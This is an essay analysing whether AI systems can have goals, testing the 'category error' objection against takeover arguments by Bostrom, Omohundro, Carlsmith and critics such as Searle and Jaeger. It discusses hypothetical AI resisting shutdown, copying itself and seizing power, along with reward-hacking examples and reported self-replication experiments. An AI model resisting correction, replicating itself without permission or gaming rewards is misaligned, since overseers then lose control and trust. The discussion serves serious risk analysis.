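# The "category error" objection to AI catastrophe arguments: can an optimiser have goals?

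## The takeover argument and the words it uses

According to the takeover argument, a capable AI system pursuing the wrong goal would gain power over humanity and keep it. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on versions of the argument since the 2000s, and it underlies much of the worry about AI catastrophe. Some critics object to the word "goal" rather than disputing, as is more usual, how capable such systems will become or how well people can control them. They say that software is mathematics running on a machine and mathematics doesn't want anything, so asking what an AI system is after is like asking what colour a number is. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his venture-capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive and so has no goals. If he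 is right, the takeover argument fails without anyone needing to estimate the probability of a takeover.

### The premises

Stripped down, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. The disputed word is in bold.

1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of those systems will pursue **goals**.
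3. Almost any **goal** can go with high intelligence, so a very capable system need not have a good one.
4. For most **goals**, power is a useful means.
5. So a sufficiently capable system with the wrong **goal** would take power from people and keep it.

Only the first premise doesn't use the word "goal". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reviewed the debate as philosophers in *Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that premises 3 and 4 both presuppose that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and thought this assumption might deserve further scrutiny. They also pointed out that the case for thinking such systems could acquire power assumes only great skill at tasks that help in getting power, not consciousness, personhood, or humanlike beliefs or desires.

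Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much longer version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It makes six claims about the years up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant systems, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that builders will find it much harder to make systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to make systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. The fourth is that some deployed systems will then seek power with severe effects, which he suggests means more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the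 destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put a rough probability on each claim and arrived at about 5% for the whole chain, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

This version uses the language of goals in its first claim. The relevant systems must have advanced capabilities, enough "strategic awareness" to represent the effects of gaining power over people, and the capacity for "agentic planning", which they must also exercise. Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He means the sort of thinking a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. The planner uses a model that links actions to outcomes, and picks the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

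Carlsmith counts a system as planning towards objectives if it does something "close enough" for that description to yield good predictions. He makes the same allowance for humans, since people also dispute whether human brains literally plan in this way. The objectives need not be simple or constant, and nobody has to be able to find them written down in the system. By this standard AlphaZero and MuZero, two programs that learned to play board games, plan towards objectives, while thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, does. He excludes a language model that only writes out a business plan on request, because it is not writing the plan in order to choose actions that serve its own objectives. By contrast, the textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* includes worms and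 thermostats among its examples of agents, on the ground that one judges an agent solely by how it acts.

Carlsmith argues that an AI system's objectives matter because a power-seeking system would work against the people who want to stop it, which is what turns an accident into a permanent loss of control. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A system that seeks no power may do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it will not work to keep that power when people step in. The word "trying" is therefore important to his argument, and muddiness about abstractions of this kind is one of his top candidates for how the whole line of thought might mislead. He considered restating the argument without agency, in terms of how a trained system's behaviour carries over to situations it never met in training. He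 was open to that, but thought the argument was strongest with something like agentic planning left in.

### Two theses about goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the third and fourth premises. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the *orthogonality thesis*, which is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence Bostrom means only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On that definition the thesis is not very surprising, because someone who is good at finding means can find them for any end. Bostrom's examples of ends are counting the grains of sand on a particular island and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

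He qualified the thesis in several ways. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal because it would lack the memory. A mind that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns logical possibility, so it implies nothing about how easily engineers could give a system a chosen goal. But it does mean we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be safe.

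Two of Bostrom's remarks bear on the category objection. He wrote that the thesis could hold even for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it clearly plays the part that beliefs and desires play in humans, so the thesis does not require ascribing human wants to software. But he also wrote that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes, in which case merely labelling a system with a goal would not give it one.

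Critics have attacked the thesis on other grounds too. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in a 2021 paper that Bales and colleagues discuss, accept it for means-ends skill. But they argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that a machine with this ability would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. I find a point they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel more convincing. Designers' intentions, training material and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems, so the goals that highly intelligent systems will actually have matter more than the goals they could have in principle.

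Premise 4 rests on the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Even the AI whose final goal is to calculate pi would have reason to acquire computers without limit and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

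The idea is older than its name. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess-playing robot that ranks possible futures by the number of games it wins. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it ranks an action that keeps it plugged in above one that doesn't, provided that it can represent the plug and that the action means giving up few games. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro concluded that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Whether that follows from a chess objective alone is disputed, but the reasoning does not mention a fear of death.

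### What a category mistake is

The phrase "category mistake" comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. He assumes the University is another building like those he has seen, but it is the way they are all organised. Ryle thought philosophers make the same mistake when they treat the mind as a second thing alongside the body.

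Ryle aimed the charge of category error at people who look for a hidden extra item behind what they can already observe. That makes the charge awkward for Andreessen's side to use. A critic who has watched a program defeat every opponent and then asks where in the code the wanting is could be making the same mistake as Ryle's visitor.

Philosophers have since used the term mostly for odd sentences such as "The number two is blue", but they have never agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* works from examples instead. They also disagree about what is wrong with such sentences, so someone who calls "this AI system has a goal" a category error could be making any of three objections.

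One charge is that the sentence is meaningless. This was Ryle's own view of category mistakes and the orthodoxy of the 1940s and 1950s, though Quine dismissed it in 1960 as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If it holds for AI systems, premises 2 to 4 and the conclusion state nothing, so they are neither true nor false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that denying a category mistake sounds as odd as asserting it. "The number two isn't blue" sounds as odd as "The number two is blue", whereas "This program has no goal" sounds like an ordinary remark that might be true. Andreessen's own denial also sounds ordinary, and he gives a reason for it, which suggests that he thinks the claim is false rather than meaningless. How a sentence sounds is weak evidence, though, because it can depend on what the listener already believes. "The priest is pregnant" sounds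 absurd only to people who assume that all priests are men, and whether talk of machines having goals sounds absurd may likewise depend on the listener's beliefs about machines.

If the objection is that it is false to say AI systems have goals, the disagreement is easier to resolve, because it is about what having a goal requires and whether any AI system meets that requirement. If the objection is correct, the takeover argument would fail at premise 2, though premises 3 and 4 could still hold for anything that does have goals.

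The remaining charge is that goal talk is a misleading metaphor. Bostrom himself warns against this, with the example of a driver who says "My car really didn't want to start this morning". The remark is harmless unless someone infers that the car could be persuaded to start. Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he notes, though doing so serves many human goals. Critics make the same complaint about premise 4. An article on the website Human Progress objects that instrumental convergence "over-analogizes AI with biologically evolved organisms". To support this charge, a critic has to identify a step in the argument that seems to follow only because the word "goal" carries human associations. The obvious step to examine is the one about the chess robot's plug.

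### Four things "its goal" can mean

A chess program that learns by playing against itself can illustrate the vocabulary. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes (the position on the board) to what it does (the next move). In a modern program the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written collectively as θ. At the end of each game the training software records a *reward* R, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

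An *optimiser* is a procedure that searches among options for one that scores high on a stated measure, and the measure is its *objective function*. During training, the options are settings of θ, and the measure is the average reward over many games:

J(θ) = average of R over games played with parameters θ

After each batch of games, the optimiser changes θ slightly to make the kinds of moves that led to wins more likely. Engineers often reverse the measure so that lower is better, and call it the *loss*. This general method, in which designers supply a reward and the system learns how to get it, is called reinforcement learning.

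Many chess programs contain a second optimiser, which runs during play. It searches through possible moves and replies, gives each resulting position a score V, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can find against good replies. It chooses among moves, whereas the training optimiser chose among parameters, and its measure is V, an estimate, possibly a poor one, of how promising a position is. A program that turns a position into a move without such a search has no identifiable second optimiser, although its network might conceivably do something similar internally.

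With that much in place, "the program's goal" could mean any of the following.

| What "its goal" means | In the chess program | How to find out what it is |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's purpose | A strong opponent that club players will pay for | Ask the designer |
| The training objective | A high average reward, J(θ) | Read the training code |
| The quantity searched for at run time | A high score V some moves ahead | Read the search code and test what raises V |
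| The outcome the program reliably produces | Checkmate, from many positions and against many opponents | Change the conditions and watch |

The last row gives the functional sense of "goal", which is an outcome that a system reliably brings about by adjusting its actions when circumstances change. If the opponent blocks one attack, the chess program finds another, and the game still ends in checkmate.

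In a good chess program the four are so similar that nobody needs to distinguish them, but in other systems they differ. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely. The outcome matched the training objective but not the designers' purpose. In another of their examples, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, but it kept doing so in places with no monsters, where the effort was wasted. Its behaviour there no longer matched even the training objective. Omohundro makes a similar distinction within his chess robot, which might keep a register of games won. A robot built to make that register as large as possible could increment the number without playing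 chess, which would be no use to a robot built to win actual games.

Nobody disputes that AI systems have goals in the first two senses, which require only that the designers had a purpose and that the training code contains a measure. The takeover argument needs more. Bales and colleagues say explicitly that the question is whether the systems themselves will have goals, not whether developers have them or whether training uses a reward signal. Carlsmith's planners either have goals in the third sense or behave so much like systems that do that we would predict the same behaviour either way, which brings them close to the fourth sense.

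Some of the disagreement over the chess robot comes from switching between these senses. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, replies to Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space its designers defined, so a strategy outside that space is impossible by definition. This is correct for an ordinary chess program. It searches only over moves on a board, and pulling the plug is not one of them. More computing power would improve its chess without adding other kinds of action to its search. But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish its goal, and his robot's objective is to win games in the world. The two sides are describing different machines under the same name, so an argument about one settles little about the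 other. The difficult cases are systems whose options include actions on the computers and people around them.

Critics have made the category objection in three versions. The first is that computers merely execute mathematics and have no motives. The second is that only living things, which must keep themselves in existence, have goals of their own, and any goal found in a machine belongs to the people who built it or use it. The third, from within machine learning, is that training adjusts a network until it scores well, but nothing in that procedure guarantees that the network ends up with the training objective or any other goal. Defenders of the takeover argument reply to all three that, for their argument, a goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, whether or not the system is alive or feels anything.

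## The case that computers have no motives

In an essay for a16z, Marc Andreessen gives the bluntest version of the claim that computers only execute mathematics. He writes that AI is "a computer program like any other" that takes input, processes it and generates output. He argues that evolution has not primed AI to fight for survival the way it primed animals and people, and that people build, own, use and control it. He calls the idea that AI will develop a mind of its own and a motive for killing us "a superstitious handwave", and says it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

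Andreessen's premises are separate, and some of them have little to do with whether AI has goals. Ownership is a legal matter, and people own dogs even though dogs want things. The fact that people built AI doesn't settle what it will do, as the boat-racing program that circled for points showed. Someone might answer that a machine's goals belong to its builders, but that needs a theory of how to tell whose goals they are, and Andreessen doesn't offer one.

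The claim that people control AI is different, because if they always do, there will be no takeover, whatever AI wants. But proponents of the takeover argument deny that people will always keep control, so Andreessen needs an independent reason to believe they will. Elsewhere, in a passage about censorship, he predicts that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". If so, it matters more that people control AI, but the prediction is no reason to think they will.

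He says AI has no goals because it isn't alive. This assumes that only living things can have goals, a view he doesn't state but some philosophers and biologists have defended. His toaster comparison doesn't support that assumption. A toaster isn't alive, but it also can't try another method when the first one fails, and either fact could explain why it has no goals.

The remaining premise is that AI is maths and code. On its own, this would also rule out motives in people, since a brain is chemistry and chemistry doesn't want anything either. Andreessen needs a reason why something that runs on code can't have motives when something that runs on chemistry can. The philosopher John Searle had spent decades defending one.

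### Searle's argument

In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in messages, and he follows the instructions to pass characters back. They take him for a fluent speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate.

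John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, relies on a distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative things, which Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Mountains and molecules are observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money and marriage are observer-relative because they exist only if people have certain attitudes.

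1. A machine's computation is observer-relative. Its electronic states change whether or not anyone is watching, but the changes count as computation only because a conscious being can interpret them that way.
2. Motives are observer-independent. Someone who wants revenge wants it whatever other people make of him.
3. So a computer has no motives of its own.
4. A malicious superintelligence would need real malice.
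5. Real malice needs consciousness, which a computer lacks.
6. So there is no real danger of "superintelligent computers rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

Searle's example for the first step is adding 2 and 2. When he does it himself, he really is adding. His pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that he can read as adding, and he finds "no psychological reality at all" in them. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post that quotes the passage at length, calls this a semantic quibble. But Searle thought it mattered because of the second step. In an earlier essay for The New York Review of Books, he had described the common-sense view that people's motives and desires cause their actions and so explain them. If a machine's "motives" exist only in our interpretation of it, they can't cause anything.

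This argument is better than Andreessen's because Searle explains what is special about code. It also doesn't depend on whether the machine is alive. Searle compared the brain to the heart. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart can, even without muscle tissue. In the same way, an artificial brain made of a very different material might be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a real one, though nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biochemistry that would take. So Searle thought machines might have motives, but that computing could never be the source of them.

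### Whether a machine's effects depend on an observer

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, accepts only part of the first step. He agrees with Searle that computation isn't intrinsic to the machine, because it depends on the designers having assigned one kind of electronic state, say a high voltage, to 1 and another to 0. They could have done it the other way round, and Preston finds nothing like this choice in physics, chemistry or biology. But he points out that merely watching a device has no bearing on whether it computes. Once the designers have chosen, there is an objective answer to what the machine is computing, just as there is an objective answer to whether a piece of paper is currency.

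Suppose a computer is steering a lorry, and overnight everyone agrees to call the high voltage 0 and the low voltage 1. Our description of the program changes completely, but the same voltages still reach the same motors and the lorry makes the same turns. Searle has to accept this, because he says the changes in electronic state are observer-independent, and so their physical effects must be too. The first step may therefore be true of the computation, but not of what the machine does to people.

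Something observer-relative can also do plenty of harm. Money is Searle's standard example of something observer-relative, and he accepted that facts about money are objective in the sense that they don't depend on anyone's preferences. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how defective code in the trading firm Knight Capital's algorithms cost it $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012. The loss was real even though, on Searle's view, both the computation and the dollars were observer-relative.

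The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, objected to Searle's distinction between what is objective and what depends on an observer in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that food doesn't fit neatly into either category, because whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, and sand is never food, whatever anyone thinks. He said the information in a train timetable is like food in this respect. Searle's published reply restated his view that all information depends on conscious minds and did not address the food example. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know, but he thought the pressing problem was what our surroundings are gradually enabling them to achieve.

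The argument also has a gap before step 3. If computation is observer-relative, running a certain program isn't enough to give a computer motives. But it could still have them because of what its circuits physically do, since Searle allows that materials other than brain tissue might produce a mind. To rule this out, he needs a further claim about circuits. In Forumite's thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called rgb objected that Searle reaches his conclusion by comparing a person with a spell-checking program, which doesn't show that all computational systems must lack psychological states.

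Searle's 1980 argument doesn't show that computers lack motives either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that it originally concerned understanding and does not directly support his later shift to consciousness and intentionality. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and these other states could hold that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language. This doesn't show that computers do have motives, and it would be reasonable to grant Searle that today's have none. His claims about malice are the bigger problem for his conclusion.

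### Whether danger needs malice

Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough, and he conceded that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he argued that behaviour is not enough when the worry is a maliciously motivated superintelligence, because the malice has to be real.

That is hard to fault as a conditional, since anyone who fears that a machine will hate us should want to know whether machines can hate. But the takeover argument has no premise about malice. MIRI points out that Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal" about conscious experience. Bostrom adds in a footnote that, contrary to Searle, a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle doesn't mention either passage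 in his review.

In a reply to other critics that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how harm can occur without malice. Suppose a system sets *n* variables to raise an objective that depends on only *k* of them. Russell says that it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because it will sacrifice them whenever doing so raises the objective. For example, suppose a program sets the controls of a factory and its objective counts only tonnes of output. If dumping more waste in the river lets the factory run slightly faster, the best setting by that measure dumps as much as the pipes will carry.

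Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. He noted that Searle's own examples, computers that drive cars and fly aircraft, can hurt people, which is why Google worked so hard to make its self-driving cars safe. He argued that computers that ran the whole world economy and kept everyone company would be far more dangerous. Such machines could also go wrong without malice, for example by distorting their own observations or by gaining approval through altering the people who give it.

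Hibbard is less fair when he says that Searle has it "backwards" in claiming that inner processes matter and external behaviour doesn't. Searle made that claim about building an artificial brain, and inner processes do matter if the aim is to make a conscious mind. They matter much less for predicting whether a machine will harm people.

Chess is the most awkward of Searle's concessions. He also held that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because a player has to be conscious of, for example, a threat to his queen. Even if he was right, Kasparov still lost. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a human-sized board while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. You would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Gaining power over people who resist seems much more like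 winning at chess than like hating someone. If behaviour is enough for winning at chess, Searle needs to explain why it isn't enough for gaining power.

His best answer probably lies in the words "all by themselves". He found it "easy to imagine" that a conscious mind could program robots to kill every human they recognised. So he accepted that machines without motives could kill people, but doubted that they would set out to do it when nobody had meant them to. But this overlooks the case Bostrom was worried about, in which people build a machine for one purpose and it does something else, as happened when Knight Capital's trading software lost the firm money.

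A defender of Searle could reply that Knight Capital suffered an accident, and that an accident doesn't work against the people trying to stop it. This is a serious reply, because Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that do. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the best response in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He doesn't accept the Chinese room argument, but he grants it for the sake of discussion and points out that Searle admits a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would contain structures that affect its behaviour as desires affect ours. Häggström calls them "z-desires", after the philosophers' zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Since people sometimes form a desire to destroy their enemies and act on it, the duplicate could form the matching z-desire and act on it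 too.

His second example, which doesn't require anyone to copy a brain, is a chess program trained by self-play. The program may start moving both rooks to the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle can say that this is only a z-desire to put the rooks there, but the program still puts them there.

Resisting people who want to stop you is outward behaviour too, so the reply shows that a lack of consciousness wouldn't prevent a takeover. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely. The chess computer can only move pieces on a board, while Häggström's other machine, which turns the galaxy into paperclips, has far more options and has somehow acquired a z-desire to remove humanity. Whether people will build anything like that is an empirical question, and Searle's argument doesn't settle it, because he accepts that the outward behaviour could be the same with or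 without a mind. Andreessen complains that believers in AI catastrophe have no testable hypothesis. But if "AI doesn't want" means what Searle meant, it implies nothing about what AI will do, so it gives no reason to expect that AI will be safe.

### Later versions

Writers still draw on Searle's argument. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after his death, uses intentionality and the Chinese room to distinguish human thought from what current AI does. Others have reached similar conclusions without relying on his theory of computation.

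GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) presents this view as a dilemma, in response to Bostrom's proposal that we give superintelligent machines our values. If machines can't have values, it makes no sense to talk about giving them ours, and "we're just talking about making safe appliances". If they can, they aren't appliances, because they have needs of their own that they can act on. But the word "just" implies that making the appliances safe is the easy part, and it might be very hard if an appliance could plan ways around its owner.

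Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a GPT-3-era essay, also thinks that ordinary engineering can deal with any real dangers of AI. He accepts that drones may kill people and that trading algorithms may lose billions, but he rejects a special fear of AI. He thinks this fear comes from taking a trait we see in ourselves, such as consciousness, intentionality or general intelligence, and imagining a "super" version of it in a machine, which he calls hyperanthropomorphic projection. Searle thought it false that computers have motives, but Rao makes the more radical charge that most popular talk of this kind is "philosophical nonsense", a phrase he takes from Ryle.

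Rao argues that a special fear of AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to be a bat, and the machine's experience surpasses ours in some way. He thinks people who fear AI argue about how far it will surpass us without establishing that it experiences anything.

Rao is more open than Searle to the idea that a computer could have experiences. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that computation could produce experience, and imagines someone replacing a salamander's neurons with silicon circuits until the whole brain is silicon. He sees no good reason why the salamander's experience must disappear along the way, and no good reason why it couldn't. In his view, GPT-3 lacked a world. An infant learns from surroundings that it can sort into itself and everything else, while GPT-3 learned from a junk heap of internet text. Rao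 thinks a robot with a body might do better, and he allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

Rao mainly adds to Searle an account of how people come to make the mistake. He says they use the word "intention" for a thermostat, where it is harmless, and then for a paperclip maximiser and an inscrutable machine god, as though it meant the same thing each time. The complaint is fair, since even Carlsmith and the AI textbook reach different verdicts on thermostats. Rao also mocks measuring intelligence by how many moves ahead a program can think, since a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. But a dispatching program can reroute the buses when a road closes, which a timetable can't do. That difference matters to anyone trying to block the road, whether or not the program experiences anything.

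His condition about experience is weaker, because he doesn't show why a good planner would be less dangerous if it felt nothing. He also describes how someone might build a machine that met his conditions, and puts the chance of success at about the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. This treats the fear as meaningful but very unlikely to come true, which is a forecast about engineering that people can dispute with evidence.

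A July 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion relies much less on the philosophy of mind. It responds to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for a treaty to ban superintelligence, and attacks three assumptions it sees behind such calls. The first is that intelligence is a measurable quantity in which machines can overtake people. The essay calls intelligence a subjective judgement, more like beauty. The second is that AI systems will improve themselves without limit. The essay replies that nearly all real processes level off. The third is that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals". The essay rejects this, along with the "preposterous" idea that they will decide to exterminate us as a nuisance.

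Two of these objections would weaken the takeover argument even if Searle were wrong about everything. If machines can't outperform people at the tasks that bring power, it doesn't matter whether they have motives. But the essay's view of intelligence doesn't quite establish that they can't, because a machine could be better than people at hacking and persuasion even if there is no single scale of intelligence. And if progress levels off, it might do so well above human ability.

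The essay also argues that a machine's purposes come from people. It says that programmers have always translated specifications into a language the computer can use, and that someone who types a prompt into a chatbot is doing the same thing in plain English. Its example is a passenger who asks a self-driving Tesla to go to the grocery store, which the car takes to mean the local Safeway. The passenger named neither the shop nor the route, so the system had to choose both. It chose well, but the takeover argument is about very powerful systems that fill in such gaps badly, which they can do without developing goals of their own.

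## The case that only living things have goals of their own

Andreessen gave no reason for thinking that only living things can have goals. Two reasons come from biology, and people often treat them as one. The first is that an organism must keep remaking itself to exist, so it has something at stake that a program lacks. If this is right, no program has goals of its own. The second is that animals got their drives to survive and dominate from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. This would show only that AI systems lack those particular drives, and they may still have many other goals.

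### How organisms make themselves

A living cell continually produces the parts that keep it going, a process biologists call *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production". Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the chemistry inside the cell to stay within narrow limits. A membrane, also made by metabolism, maintains that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves. If the cycle stops, the cell dies. A candle flame also needs a constant supply of fuel, but it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

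Jaeger (2024) makes the fullest case against machine goals on these grounds in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*. He argues that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and that nobody gave it this goal. Even a bacterium swimming towards food is pursuing a goal of its own, without thought or intention. A program's goals come from the people who supplied its instructions, data and objective. Jaeger thinks this holds even for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text with little direct instruction, because someone still set them the task of completing text.

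Autopoiesis is the first of three differences he finds between organisms and algorithms. The second is embodiment. Engineers design computers to run many different programs and keep software as separate from hardware as they can. A cell has no such separation, because its genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. A program can therefore be stored for years and run again unchanged, whereas a cell has to keep working to exist.

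Third, Jaeger says that algorithms exist in "small" worlds of code and formatted data, where every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a finite set of possible solutions. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, so they have to work out what matters before they can solve anything. A bacterium can do this well enough to tell food from poison. Jaeger argues that nothing matters to an algorithm in that way, so it "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive", and that using words like "agency" for it is a category error.

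Jaeger draws on enactivism, a school of thought that understands minds through the activity of living bodies. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed an influential enactivist definition of agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, to be the source of what it does there, and to regulate its actions by its own norms. Acting in this way helps keep the agent in existence. Their model case is a very simple cell, but they don't restrict the definition to living things, so a machine that sustained itself in the right way would qualify.

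Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that today's language models play no part in keeping themselves powered. A data centre's hardware and staff do that, and if the power failed, the models would stop. He calls such systems *allopoietic*, because they produce something other than themselves, and *allotelic*, because their goals come from whoever writes the prompt.

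Jaeger inferred that an AI system "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment" was extremely unlikely, but this now looks less secure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reply to Boudry*, by the biologist Viktor Müller with Steels and Szathmáry (2026), cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. Jaeger could correctly answer that these systems never left the digital world, but that world includes other people's computers.

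A program that copies itself to another server still isn't autopoietic, because people have to build the server and supply the power. So if a goal "of its own" has to arise from self-maintenance, Jaeger is right that today's AI systems have none, but it isn't clear why this should reassure anyone.

### Goals that come from outside

Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, select among tasks without direct human intervention, and contain models of the physical world. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires little more than this, and the system need not have chosen its objectives.

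A system can also pursue a goal that people gave it in ways they never wanted. Heylighen, who agrees with Jaeger about where AI systems get their goals, illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He accepts that the problem is real in reinforcement learning, where systems exploit loopholes in the reward. The racing boat that circled for points got its objective entirely from people, who didn't want it to circle.

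Human goals have a similar history. Nobody chooses to get hungry or to care about status. *Instrumental succession* (2026), a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, describes the human mind as piloting the body towards opportunities to replicate its genes. People still have the desires that natural selection gave their ancestors, but they can act on them in ways that defeat the reason those desires evolved, as they do when they use contraception.

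Jaeger's answer to this comparison is that natural selection isn't an agent with purposes to impose, and that a person's hunger arises from the workings of her own body. But this changes the test from where a goal came from to where it is now. A trained network's dispositions are in its own parameters, whoever set up the training. Organisms can also get goals from someone else's purposes. Farmers bred collies to herd sheep, and a collie with no sheep may try to herd children. It would be strange to call that urge the farmer's. Jaeger could reply that the collie is alive and the network isn't, but then the outside origin of a goal no longer matters, and he would need to explain why it makes a difference to anyone in a system's way whether that system is alive.

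### Drives that natural selection gave to animals

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument from evolved drives in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. They argue that intelligence is a means to an end, like horns or claws, and doesn't supply the end. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution, among often violent primates. Orangutans, however, are intelligent and mostly solitary. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so LeCun and Zador suggest dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI systems didn't have to survive natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

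LeCun and Zador deny that machines will have certain goals, but they accept that machines can have goals. They write that in AI, intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that a machine can pursue a goal. This claim is also close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, premise 3 of the takeover argument. They dispute premise 4, that power is a useful means to most goals. But they argue only that machines will have no instinct for power, and a machine might seek power because it was useful, as Stuart Russell argued against LeCun in a 2019 exchange.

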